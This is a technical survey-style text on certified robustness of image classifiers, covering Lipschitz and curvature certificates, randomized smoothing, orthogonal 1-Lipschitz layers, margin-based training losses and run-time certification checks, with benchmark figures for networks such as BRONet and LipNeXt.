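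Exact verification means deciding whether any input within a given distance of the original input gets a different prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katz and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete for ReLU networks. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check an adversarial example once they have it. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to give each variable the value 0 or 1 so that every clause, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is true. The encoding uses two kinds of terms:

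- For each clause, a term such as $\max(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1-c))$, which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each variable, a term $a - \max(0, 2a - 1)$, which for values from 0 to 1 is zero only at 0 and 1.

Let the score be the sum of all these terms minus 0.1. Any solution of the puzzle gives a score of −0.1. Conversely, if some input with coordinates between 0 and 1 has a negative score, all its coordinates are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and rounding them gives a solution. The score is positive at the centre, where every variable is 1/2. The prediction there is therefore stable within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

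NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but exact methods work on small networks. If we fix which units are on, a ReLU network is affine, and finding its lowest score under an $\ell_\infty$ limit is a linear program. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations. *Branch-and-bound* methods avoid checking them all by computing a bound for a whole region and splitting the region only if the bound is inconclusive. Many practical verifiers are incomplete, meaning they sometimes return "unknown" for a stable prediction.

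Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes it for small piecewise linear networks. For one of them, the global constant was 4.23 and took six minutes to compute. With each input coordinate restricted to values between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took 5.1 seconds. Even an exact constant need not give the exact distance. In the one-dimensional example, the global constant of 10 is exact, but the certificate is still only about a sixth of the true distance.

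### Tighter local bounds

Confining the input to a small region limits the range of values each hidden unit can receive. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout the region outputs zero, and one whose input stays positive is linear. Only the units whose input can take either sign loosen the bounds on the network's output. Han and Kim describe a 2022 method that combines this kind of bound propagation with branch-and-bound, and report that its bounds are nearly as tight as those from exact integer programming and that it handles larger networks.

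Another approach treats the layers jointly instead of multiplying their constants. LipSDP, a method from 2019, finds a Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. Solving the program becomes very slow for large networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* splits it into small problems and uses information about the input region, which makes it faster and gives tighter constants than global methods.

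A certificate at $x$ also doesn't need a full Lipschitz constant, which covers every pair of points. Entesari and colleagues compare only $x$ with other points, as in their curvature bound, which gives an *anchored* Lipschitz constant. For tanh, the ordinary constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is less than 0.582.

### Certificates from curvature

The lower limit in the earlier curvature bound is also a certificate if $H$ is a proven bound on how fast the gradient can change. Its advantage is that it uses the actual gradient norm $g$ at the input. Entesari and colleagues give a condition for it to be at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate, which for a single score simplifies to

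$$H \le \frac{2L(L - g)}{f(x)}.$$

Suppose the score is 1, with $g = 1$ and $L = 10$. The Lipschitz certificate is then 0.1. The curvature certificate is larger than this for any $H$ below 180, and equals about 0.27 when $H = 20$.

Singla and Feizi introduced certificates of this kind in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They choose a number $\eta$ and minimize

$$\tfrac12 \|z - x\|_2^2 + \eta f(z)$$

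over all points $z$. At a boundary point the second term is zero, so the minimum is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. Every $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and the best one gives the certificate.

The minimization is normally intractable. But if all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, the expression is convex for every $\eta$ between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$, and standard methods can minimize it. If the solution for the best $\eta$ lies on the boundary, it is the nearest boundary point, so the certificate equals the true distance. In MNIST networks trained with a curvature penalty, this happened for 44% of inputs when the network had two layers, 23% when it had three and 20% when it had four. Without the penalty, the share was 2% or less.

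The penalty is needed because the bound on the Hessian also multiplies layer norms. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified MNIST images with a certificate above 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, for networks with sigmoid units.

| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.2 | 83.5 | 95.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |

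The penalty alone reduced ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point. For the ordinary four-layer network, the curvature method gave an average certificate of only 0.005, while CROWN, which bounds a network between linear functions, gave 0.195. The curvature method's average was larger than CROWN's at all three depths with the penalty, but only for the two-layer network without it (0.485 against 0.284). These figures come from 150 images per network. They consider only the class with the second-highest score, so they may be too high as guarantees against every wrong class.

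Singla and Feizi tested mostly small fully connected networks. Entesari and colleagues extended curvature certificates to convolutional and residual networks and replaced the optimization with a closed formula. On CIFAR-10, they compared a curvature penalty with a method based on Lipschitz constants, using the same six-layer design. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certificate of at least a given radius. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, it was 52.1% with the curvature penalty and 42.7% without it. At 108/255, it was 29.2% with the penalty and 12.6% without it.

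The upper limit from the curvature bound also proves that a successful attack exists without running one. For another CIFAR-10 network, the two limits together showed that the true robust accuracy at 36/255 was between 47.16% and 49.74%.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) takes the expansion one order further. It uses the actual Hessian at the input and bounds how fast the Hessian can change, so the error term grows with the cube of the distance. In branch-and-bound on a small network that controls a simulated drone, this reduced the number of regions from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance ten times stricter, it still needed far fewer regions but saved almost no time. The experiments did not include image classifiers.

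### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* changes the classifier so that a Lipschitz constant is known in advance. The new classifier runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts the class that the network outputs most often. This works with any network, because the smoothness comes from averaging over the noise.

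Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns a particular class to $x$ after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each coordinate, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The score to use for this class is $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$, which has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$ in the $\ell_2$ norm.

To see why, let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise, so that the noisy input is $x + \sigma z$. The slope of $p$ in a unit direction $u$ is $1/\sigma$ times the average of $u \cdot z$, counting only the noise vectors that produce this class and taking the others as zero. These vectors have total probability $p$. The average is largest if they are the ones with the highest values of $u \cdot z$, and it then equals $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$. So

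$$\|\nabla p(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)))}{\sigma}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is $\nabla p$ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so its norm is at most $1/\sigma$.

Each class's score has this constant separately, so the factor is 2. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the certificate is

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2/\sigma}.$$

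This radius is again a score margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the numerator is $1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56$ and the denominator is 4, so the radius is 0.64. If the original classifier is linear and has two classes, the radius is exactly the distance to its boundary.

The choice of score also affects the radius. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the smoothed classifier's radius as a margin divided by the product of $\sqrt 2$ and a Lipschitz constant, which is the vector version of the certificate. Using the probabilities as scores gives a valid but smaller radius. Each probability has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.80 when $\sigma = 0.5$, so the radius in the example would be $0.8/1.6 = 0.5$.

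The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. The certifier instead uses a lower confidence limit, estimated from noisy copies of the input. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning class, the 99.9% limit is about 0.87. With $p_B$ then set to at most 0.13, the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. The procedure can still overstate the radius with a probability of at most 0.1% for each input, which means up to ten wrong certificates on average over 10,000 test images.

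A vote share is an average of zeros and ones, so its sampling error has a known limit for any network. CLEVER's sampling, by contrast, can miss a few points where the gradient is arbitrarily large.

Large radii require many samples. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on the winning class's probability is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 1.91. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so every prediction needs its own vote. The original network may still have a decision boundary very close to the input.

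## How are networks built so that their guarantees are large?

Designers get large certificates by building a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, and by training it with a loss that rewards large score margins. The score margin divided by $\sqrt2$ is then a certificate that can be computed with one evaluation of the network. The best such network for CIFAR-10 classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, but the best figures for ImageNet are 57.0% and 41.2%. A related design keeps the gradient norm equal to 1 almost everywhere, which brings the certificate close to the true distance to the decision boundary.

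### Layers that never increase distances

A function is *1-Lipschitz* if any two outputs are no farther apart than their inputs. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, because no layer can enlarge a perturbation. The earlier certificate for a vector of scores then applies with $L = 1$, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt2$.

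Requiring a network to be 1-Lipschitz doesn't limit which decision boundaries are possible. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and the same robustness. That constant is hard to find for an ordinary network, but 1-Lipschitz layers guarantee a bound of 1 from the start, so training can focus on the score margin.

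A layer that shrinks distances is also 1-Lipschitz, but it reduces the score margin unnecessarily. Most designs therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. These matrices scale all directions equally, so the mismatch between layers that loosened the earlier product bound cannot arise.

The units between the linear layers matter for the same reason. A ReLU maps −1 and −5 to the same output, so it can erase the distance between two inputs. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use *MaxMin*, which sorts the values in each pair, so that $(-1, 3)$ becomes $(3, -1)$ and no length is lost. The absolute value also preserves length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies it to some of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Together with rotations, this can reproduce MaxMin, because the larger and smaller of $a$ and $b$ are $(a + b)/2 \pm |a - b|/2$.

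In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's score margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certificate of about 0.24, which means that its score margin is only about 0.34. Its certified distance is therefore more than three times the ResNet's distance, even though its score margin is 30 times smaller. The true difference in distance is at least this large, because 0.07 is an upper limit on the ResNet's distance to the decision boundary and 0.24 is a lower limit on the 1-Lipschitz network's.

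### Three ways to keep weights orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes a weight matrix $W$ without regard to orthogonality. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, as an early design called Parseval Networks does:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length one. As Brau and colleagues show, gradient descent on the penalty alone, with the right step size, is the same as a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

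Running this algorithm to the end after every weight update would take too long. In practice, implementations run only a few steps, so the weights are only approximately orthogonal. The small errors compound with depth. If each of 32 layers stretches distances by 1%, the network may stretch them by 37%, and a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be wrong.

Another remedy is *parameterisation*, in which training adjusts a free matrix $V$ and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal $W$. The block reflector layer that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced uses

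$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are linearly independent. The matrix $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects a vector onto the space that those columns span. Subtracting the projection twice reverses that part of the vector and keeps the perpendicular part, so the length stays the same.

For example, let $V$ be the single column $(1, 2)$. Then $V^\top V = 5$, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

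This matrix maps $(3, 4)$ to $(-1.4, -4.8)$, and both vectors have length 5. Ordinary gradient descent can change $V$ to any other nonzero column, and $W$ will still be orthogonal.

$V$ needs fewer columns than rows, because if $V$ is square, $W$ is always $-I$ and the layer can't learn anything. $W$ is also always symmetric, so one layer can't represent a quarter turn, although two layers in a row can. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of these layers were still as accurate as networks with other orthogonal layers.

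Convolutions need an extra step, because making a convolution's small kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution itself orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and the formula then applies to each matrix. Some earlier parameterisations approximate the orthogonal matrix by a truncated series or an iterative method, but the formula from Lai and colleagues needs no such approximation. They report that one of the earlier parameterisations, LOT, can lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic, which would invalidate the certificates.

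The remaining approach changes the optimizer, so that each update moves $W$ from one orthogonal matrix to another. In two dimensions, suppose an update multiplies $W$ by

$$I + A, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This turns every vector by almost 0.1 radians but also lengthens it by 0.5%. After 1,000 such updates, vectors would be about 145 times too long. Multiplying by the matrix exponential $e^A$ instead turns every vector by exactly 0.1 radians and keeps its length the same. In any dimension, multiplying by $e^A$ preserves lengths if $A^\top = -A$, and projecting the gradient onto the directions that keep $W$ orthogonal gives an $A$ of this form.

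The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, so LipNeXt uses only the first few terms of its series when $A$ is small. This approximation is accurate because large networks train with small steps. Once per epoch, LipNeXt also replaces each $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated error. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found such an update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt does without them by mixing the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix, moving some of the mixed channels by one pixel, and then reversing the mixing. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its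 sign.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, don't fit this scheme because of their *attention* layers. Attention replaces each element of a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens themselves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm.

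Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. With $N$ tokens, the output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{a x_i x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{a x_i x_j}},$$

where $a$ is a nonzero constant that comes from the weights. If $x_i = 0$, all the exponentials equal 1 and $y_i$ is the plain average. Moving $x_i$ away from zero shifts weight toward the large tokens or the small ones, which matters more when the tokens are spread out. The derivative there is

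$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac1N + a \operatorname{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N).$$

With $a = 1$, the derivative is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, such as images, whose pixel values are bounded. The constant depends on the size of that set, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both the sequence length $N$ and the norm of the input. Kim and colleagues proposed computing the attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. With a further restriction on the weight matrices, this version is Lipschitz everywhere, but its $\ell_2$ bound still grows roughly as $\sqrt N \log N$.

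Limiting a transformer's Lipschitz constant can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which would make a certificate based on it worthless. The true constant may be far smaller, since such bounds are loose.

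Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipShiFT* (2025) certifies a vision transformer at a radius of 36/255, but its architecture is based on shifts, like LipNeXt's.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate and still have certificates close to zero, so the training loss has to penalize small margins. Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A correct prediction has a certificate of at least $\varepsilon$ when $M \ge \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the margin has to be at least about 0.2.

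The *hinge loss* asks for this directly:

$$\max(0,\; \sqrt2\,\varepsilon - M).$$

It is zero for images that already have the required certificate and grows linearly with the shortfall for the others.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of only 55%, so the loss pushes a certified image almost as hard as a misclassified one. *Offset cross-entropy* corrects this by subtracting an offset $m$, typically $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, from the correct class's score and dividing all the scores by a temperature $t$ before the softmax. With two classes, the loss is

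$$t \ln\left(1 + e^{(m - M)/t}\right).$$

When $t$ is small, this loss is nearly the hinge loss with target $m$. When $t$ is large, it is nearly a constant minus $M/2$, so a given increase in the margin lowers the loss by about the same amount however large the margin already is. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature $t$ improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

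Béthune and colleagues studied both ends of this range. At one end is the score with the largest average margin among those with a Lipschitz constant of 1, where misclassified inputs count as negative. For some pairs of classes that don't overlap, this score misclassifies almost half of the inputs. At the other end, a small 1-Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz limit also did not stop another network from learning random labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. Béthune and colleagues blame part of the poor reputation of these networks on leaving the temperature at its default value.

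GloRo turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an extra class with the score

$$\max_{j \ne c} f_j(x) + \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the class with the highest original score, and then applies ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class wins exactly when the prediction lacks a certificate of $\varepsilon$. At a radius of 36/255 with $L = 1$, scores of 1.0 and 0.9 give the extra class 1.1, so the network abstains. Scores of 1.0 and 0.7 give it 0.9, and the prediction stands. A later loss called EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes separately for each image.

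A Lipschitz network can't enlarge every margin at once, and *logit annealing* addresses this problem. Lai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average margin loss over the training set, which rises as the Lipschitz constant falls. An earlier method rewarded larger margins on correctly classified images in proportion to their size, so it kept using capacity on images that were already safe. Logit annealing instead multiplies the offset cross-entropy by $(1 - p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is 0.25 for an image with $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 for one with $p = 0.9$.

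On CIFAR-100, the median certificate was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. For the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, however, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.2% to 70.6% but lowered it at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

### The best certified accuracies

BRONet, which combines the block reflector layer with logit annealing, had the best overall results in 2025, and LipNeXt surpassed it in January 2026. The table gives percentages of test images. The last two columns show certified robust accuracy at two $\ell_2$ radii, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

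| Dataset | Network | Generated training images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
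| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from size. Its best CIFAR networks have 512 million parameters and its best ImageNet network has 2 billion, while the BRONets have fewer than 100 million. At a similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt certified 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 and BRONet 70.6%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. But LipNeXt kept improving as it grew, whereas earlier Lipschitz designs had stopped, and this is arguably the more important result.

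Hu and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network for a radius of 1, a radius more common in work on randomized smoothing. It certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points lower than that of the network trained for 36/255. The same trade-off between accuracy and certification at larger radii explains the one CIFAR-10 result that LipNeXt did not beat without generated images. An older network called AOL certified 49.0% at 108/255, compared with LipNeXt's 45.9%, but classified only 71.6% of images correctly.

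All these radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 gray levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a level. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it can change every value by 0.09 of a level.

Networks without certificates appear to withstand much larger changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks. The leaderboard's best figures for CIFAR-100 are 75.22% and 42.66%. The attacks on both datasets use $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, which can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74 in a CIFAR image, about 12 times 36/255.

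The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, since the $\ell_\infty$ limit also excludes some short perturbations, such as a 36-level change to one pixel. A better attack could also lower the leaderboard figures, but not a valid certified accuracy.

### What more data adds

More training data reliably raises certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured this for 1-Lipschitz networks and concluded that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

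They also use an artificial problem to prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One more coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A classifier that uses this coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, and it can't infer the labels of combinations missing from the training examples.

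With 1,000 examples, the proof uses 16 large coordinates, which have 65,536 possible combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, so no learning method can reach an average robust accuracy of 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

Real images have a milder version of the same property. Prach and Lampert found directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation among images but are enough for good ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on these directions. 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly and failed only on new ones, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

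Without generated training images, growing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added images from a generative model, the larger network's certified accuracy rose to 54.9%.

Generated images seem to help less than real ones, though. Lai and colleagues used 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, about 80 times the original 50,000. That is more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points at 5 points each, but BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by only about 8. The gain per doubling may also shrink as accuracy rises.

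Uncertified training faces a similar limit. Training the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench took 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues report that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ operations, according to the trend the network's developers fitted.

### When the score equals the distance

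A certificate from a 1-Lipschitz score is usually smaller than the distance to the boundary, because the score may fall more slowly than the Lipschitz limit allows. If the score always fell at the maximum rate along the shortest path to the boundary, it would equal the distance. A classifier with this property is called a *signed distance classifier*.

*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the score is smooth on an open set containing the whole decision boundary, and its gradient has $\ell_2$ norm 1 throughout that set, then the score equals the signed distance to the boundary on some open set around it. There, the score margin, the geometric margin and the boundary distance are equal for a correct prediction.

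Because the gradient has norm 1 on the set, the score rises by exactly the length of any path that starts at the boundary and follows the gradient. No other path in the set can raise the score faster, so this path is the shortest between its endpoints and must be straight. A point with score 0.3 is therefore 0.3 from the boundary, as long as it is close enough to the boundary that no shorter route leaves the set.

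Only an affine score can be smooth and satisfy the condition everywhere. The straight lines that follow the gradient leave the boundary at right angles. If the boundary is curved, the lines on its inner side converge, like the radii of a circle at its centre. Where they meet, the gradient would have to point in several directions at once. Only a flat boundary avoids this, and its signed distance function is affine. The unit sphere is curved, so the earlier score $\|x\|_2 - 1$, which gives exact distances to it, has a kink at the centre.

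A score function that is allowed to have kinks can give the exact distance to almost any boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that for any binary classifier whose two class regions are closed sets, there is a 1-Lipschitz score that makes the same predictions and has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere. Two closed regions that don't overlap must have a gap between them, so the classifier in this result labels only the possible data, not every point in space.

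The proof constructs the score as the distance to the boundary, the set of points equally far from the two regions, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. The scores of two points on the same side differ by at most the distance between the points, by the triangle inequality. The same bound holds for two points on opposite sides, because the line segment between them crosses the boundary and their distances to the boundary therefore add up to at most the segment's length. Wherever the nearest boundary point is unique, moving straight toward it lowers the distance to the boundary at a rate of exactly 1.

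The 1-Lipschitz limit therefore restricts the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, which is nearly a fractal. However, the network was trained on the correct distances. These are unknown for real images, and the theorem doesn't imply that training on labels will find such a score.

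### Unitary-gradient networks

The networks in the 2023 paper have a gradient of norm 1 wherever the gradient exists. Each hidden layer's matrix of derivatives has perpendicular rows of length 1, so backpropagation preserves the gradient's length. In the last layer, the difference between any two classes' weight vectors must have length 1. Perpendicular vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$ satisfy this, because the squared length of their difference is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Every difference between two scores then has a gradient of norm 1, so the certificate equals the score margin, without the factor $\sqrt2$.

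These conditions rule out several common components. No layer can have more outputs than inputs, although image networks usually add channels as they go deeper. The design adds channels by rearranging each block of four pixels into four channels. It uses the absolute value or a sorting unit such as MaxMin instead of ReLUs, and omits batch normalization and residual connections.

Because these units have kinks, the theorem doesn't guarantee exact distances. For example, the score $0.5 + |x - 0.5|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kink. At $x = 0$ the score gives a certificate of 1, which is valid but too small, because the score never reaches 0 and so there is no boundary.

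Brau and colleagues tested how close the certificates came to the true distance on CIFAR-10, using attacks to estimate that distance. The table compares one unitary-gradient network with three 1-Lipschitz networks. Normalization here means the standard rescaling of each colour channel.

| Network | Accuracy, raw images (%) | Accuracy, normalized (%) | Certificate / distance, raw | Certificate / distance, normalized |
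|---|---|---|---|---|
| LargeConvNet | 72.2 | 79.0 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LipConvNet5 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ResNet9 | 66.4 | 78.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Unitary-gradient | 70.4 | 72.6 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

On normalized images, the certificate was on average 96% of the distance the attack found. The true ratio may be slightly higher, since an attack can overestimate the distance. The ratio for raw images is lower partly because those attacks had to produce valid pixel values, which can only lengthen the distance. The ratios cover only the about 7,000 of 10,000 test images that the network classified correctly and for which the attack converged.

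The unitary-gradient network gives exact distances, but at the expense of accuracy on normalized images, where it was more than 5 points behind the others. Enlarging the images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels reduced this loss. A unitary-gradient network then classified 78.5% of raw images correctly and had higher certified accuracy than the other three networks at every radius tested up to 0.5. LipNeXt reached 92.7%, but with a far larger network and millions of extra images. The unitary-gradient experiments covered only CIFAR-10, and Brau and colleagues name datasets with many classes as an open problem.

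## How are margin certificates used, and do they hold on real computers?

A system that uses margin certificates accepts a prediction if its certified radius exceeds a required radius, and flags it otherwise. The check takes a few milliseconds per input. It guarantees that small changes to the input can't alter the prediction, but not that the prediction is right. For one CIFAR-10 network, 22% of the certified predictions were wrong. The guarantee also holds only if the code is correct and the arithmetic is exact. A bug in the reference code for GloRo produced false certificates for at least 8,682 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. A stricter condition allows for rounding, but reduces the share of certified images by 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 27 on CIFAR-10.

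### The check at run time

Most of the work happens once, before the network goes into use, when a program computes the Lipschitz constants of the score gaps. Each input then takes three steps:

1. Evaluate the network and find the class $c$ with the highest score.
2. Compute the certified radius, which is the smallest ratio of a rival's score gap to its constant.
3. Accept the prediction if this radius exceeds the required radius $\varepsilon$, and flag it otherwise.

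Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5, and the constants are 1 for the second-place class and 3 for the third. Dividing each class's gap from the top score by its constant gives 0.6 and 0.5. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.5, which comes from the third-place class. The system therefore accepts the prediction if $\varepsilon = 0.4$ but flags it if $\varepsilon = 0.55$.

The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* takes about 8 milliseconds to check one set of scores, however large the network is. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest responding to a flagged input with human review in content moderation, a second identity check in face recognition and a safe stop in a self-driving car. These scenarios are hypothetical,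 and the results below come from tests on datasets, not from deployed systems.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. On MNIST, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of test images, and 95.40% of the test set was both certified and correctly classified. On CIFAR-10, it certified 46.12% of test images, but only 35.95% of the test set was both certified and correctly classified.

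The guarantee also applies only to changes within the chosen radius, measured in the chosen norm. The MNIST certificates cover $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They don't cover brightening all 784 pixels by 0.02, or about five gray levels, because that change has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.56. Small rotations and shifts can have even larger $\ell_2$ sizes.

An ordinary input may be flagged because it lies near the decision boundary or because the Lipschitz constant is too loose to certify it, so a flag is not evidence of an attack.

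### Detecting attacks on existing classifiers

The same check can detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to a point $\hat{x}$ with a different prediction. The certified radius at $\hat{x}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, because $x$ lies within that distance. A system that refuses every input without a certified radius greater than $\varepsilon$ therefore refuses every such attack.

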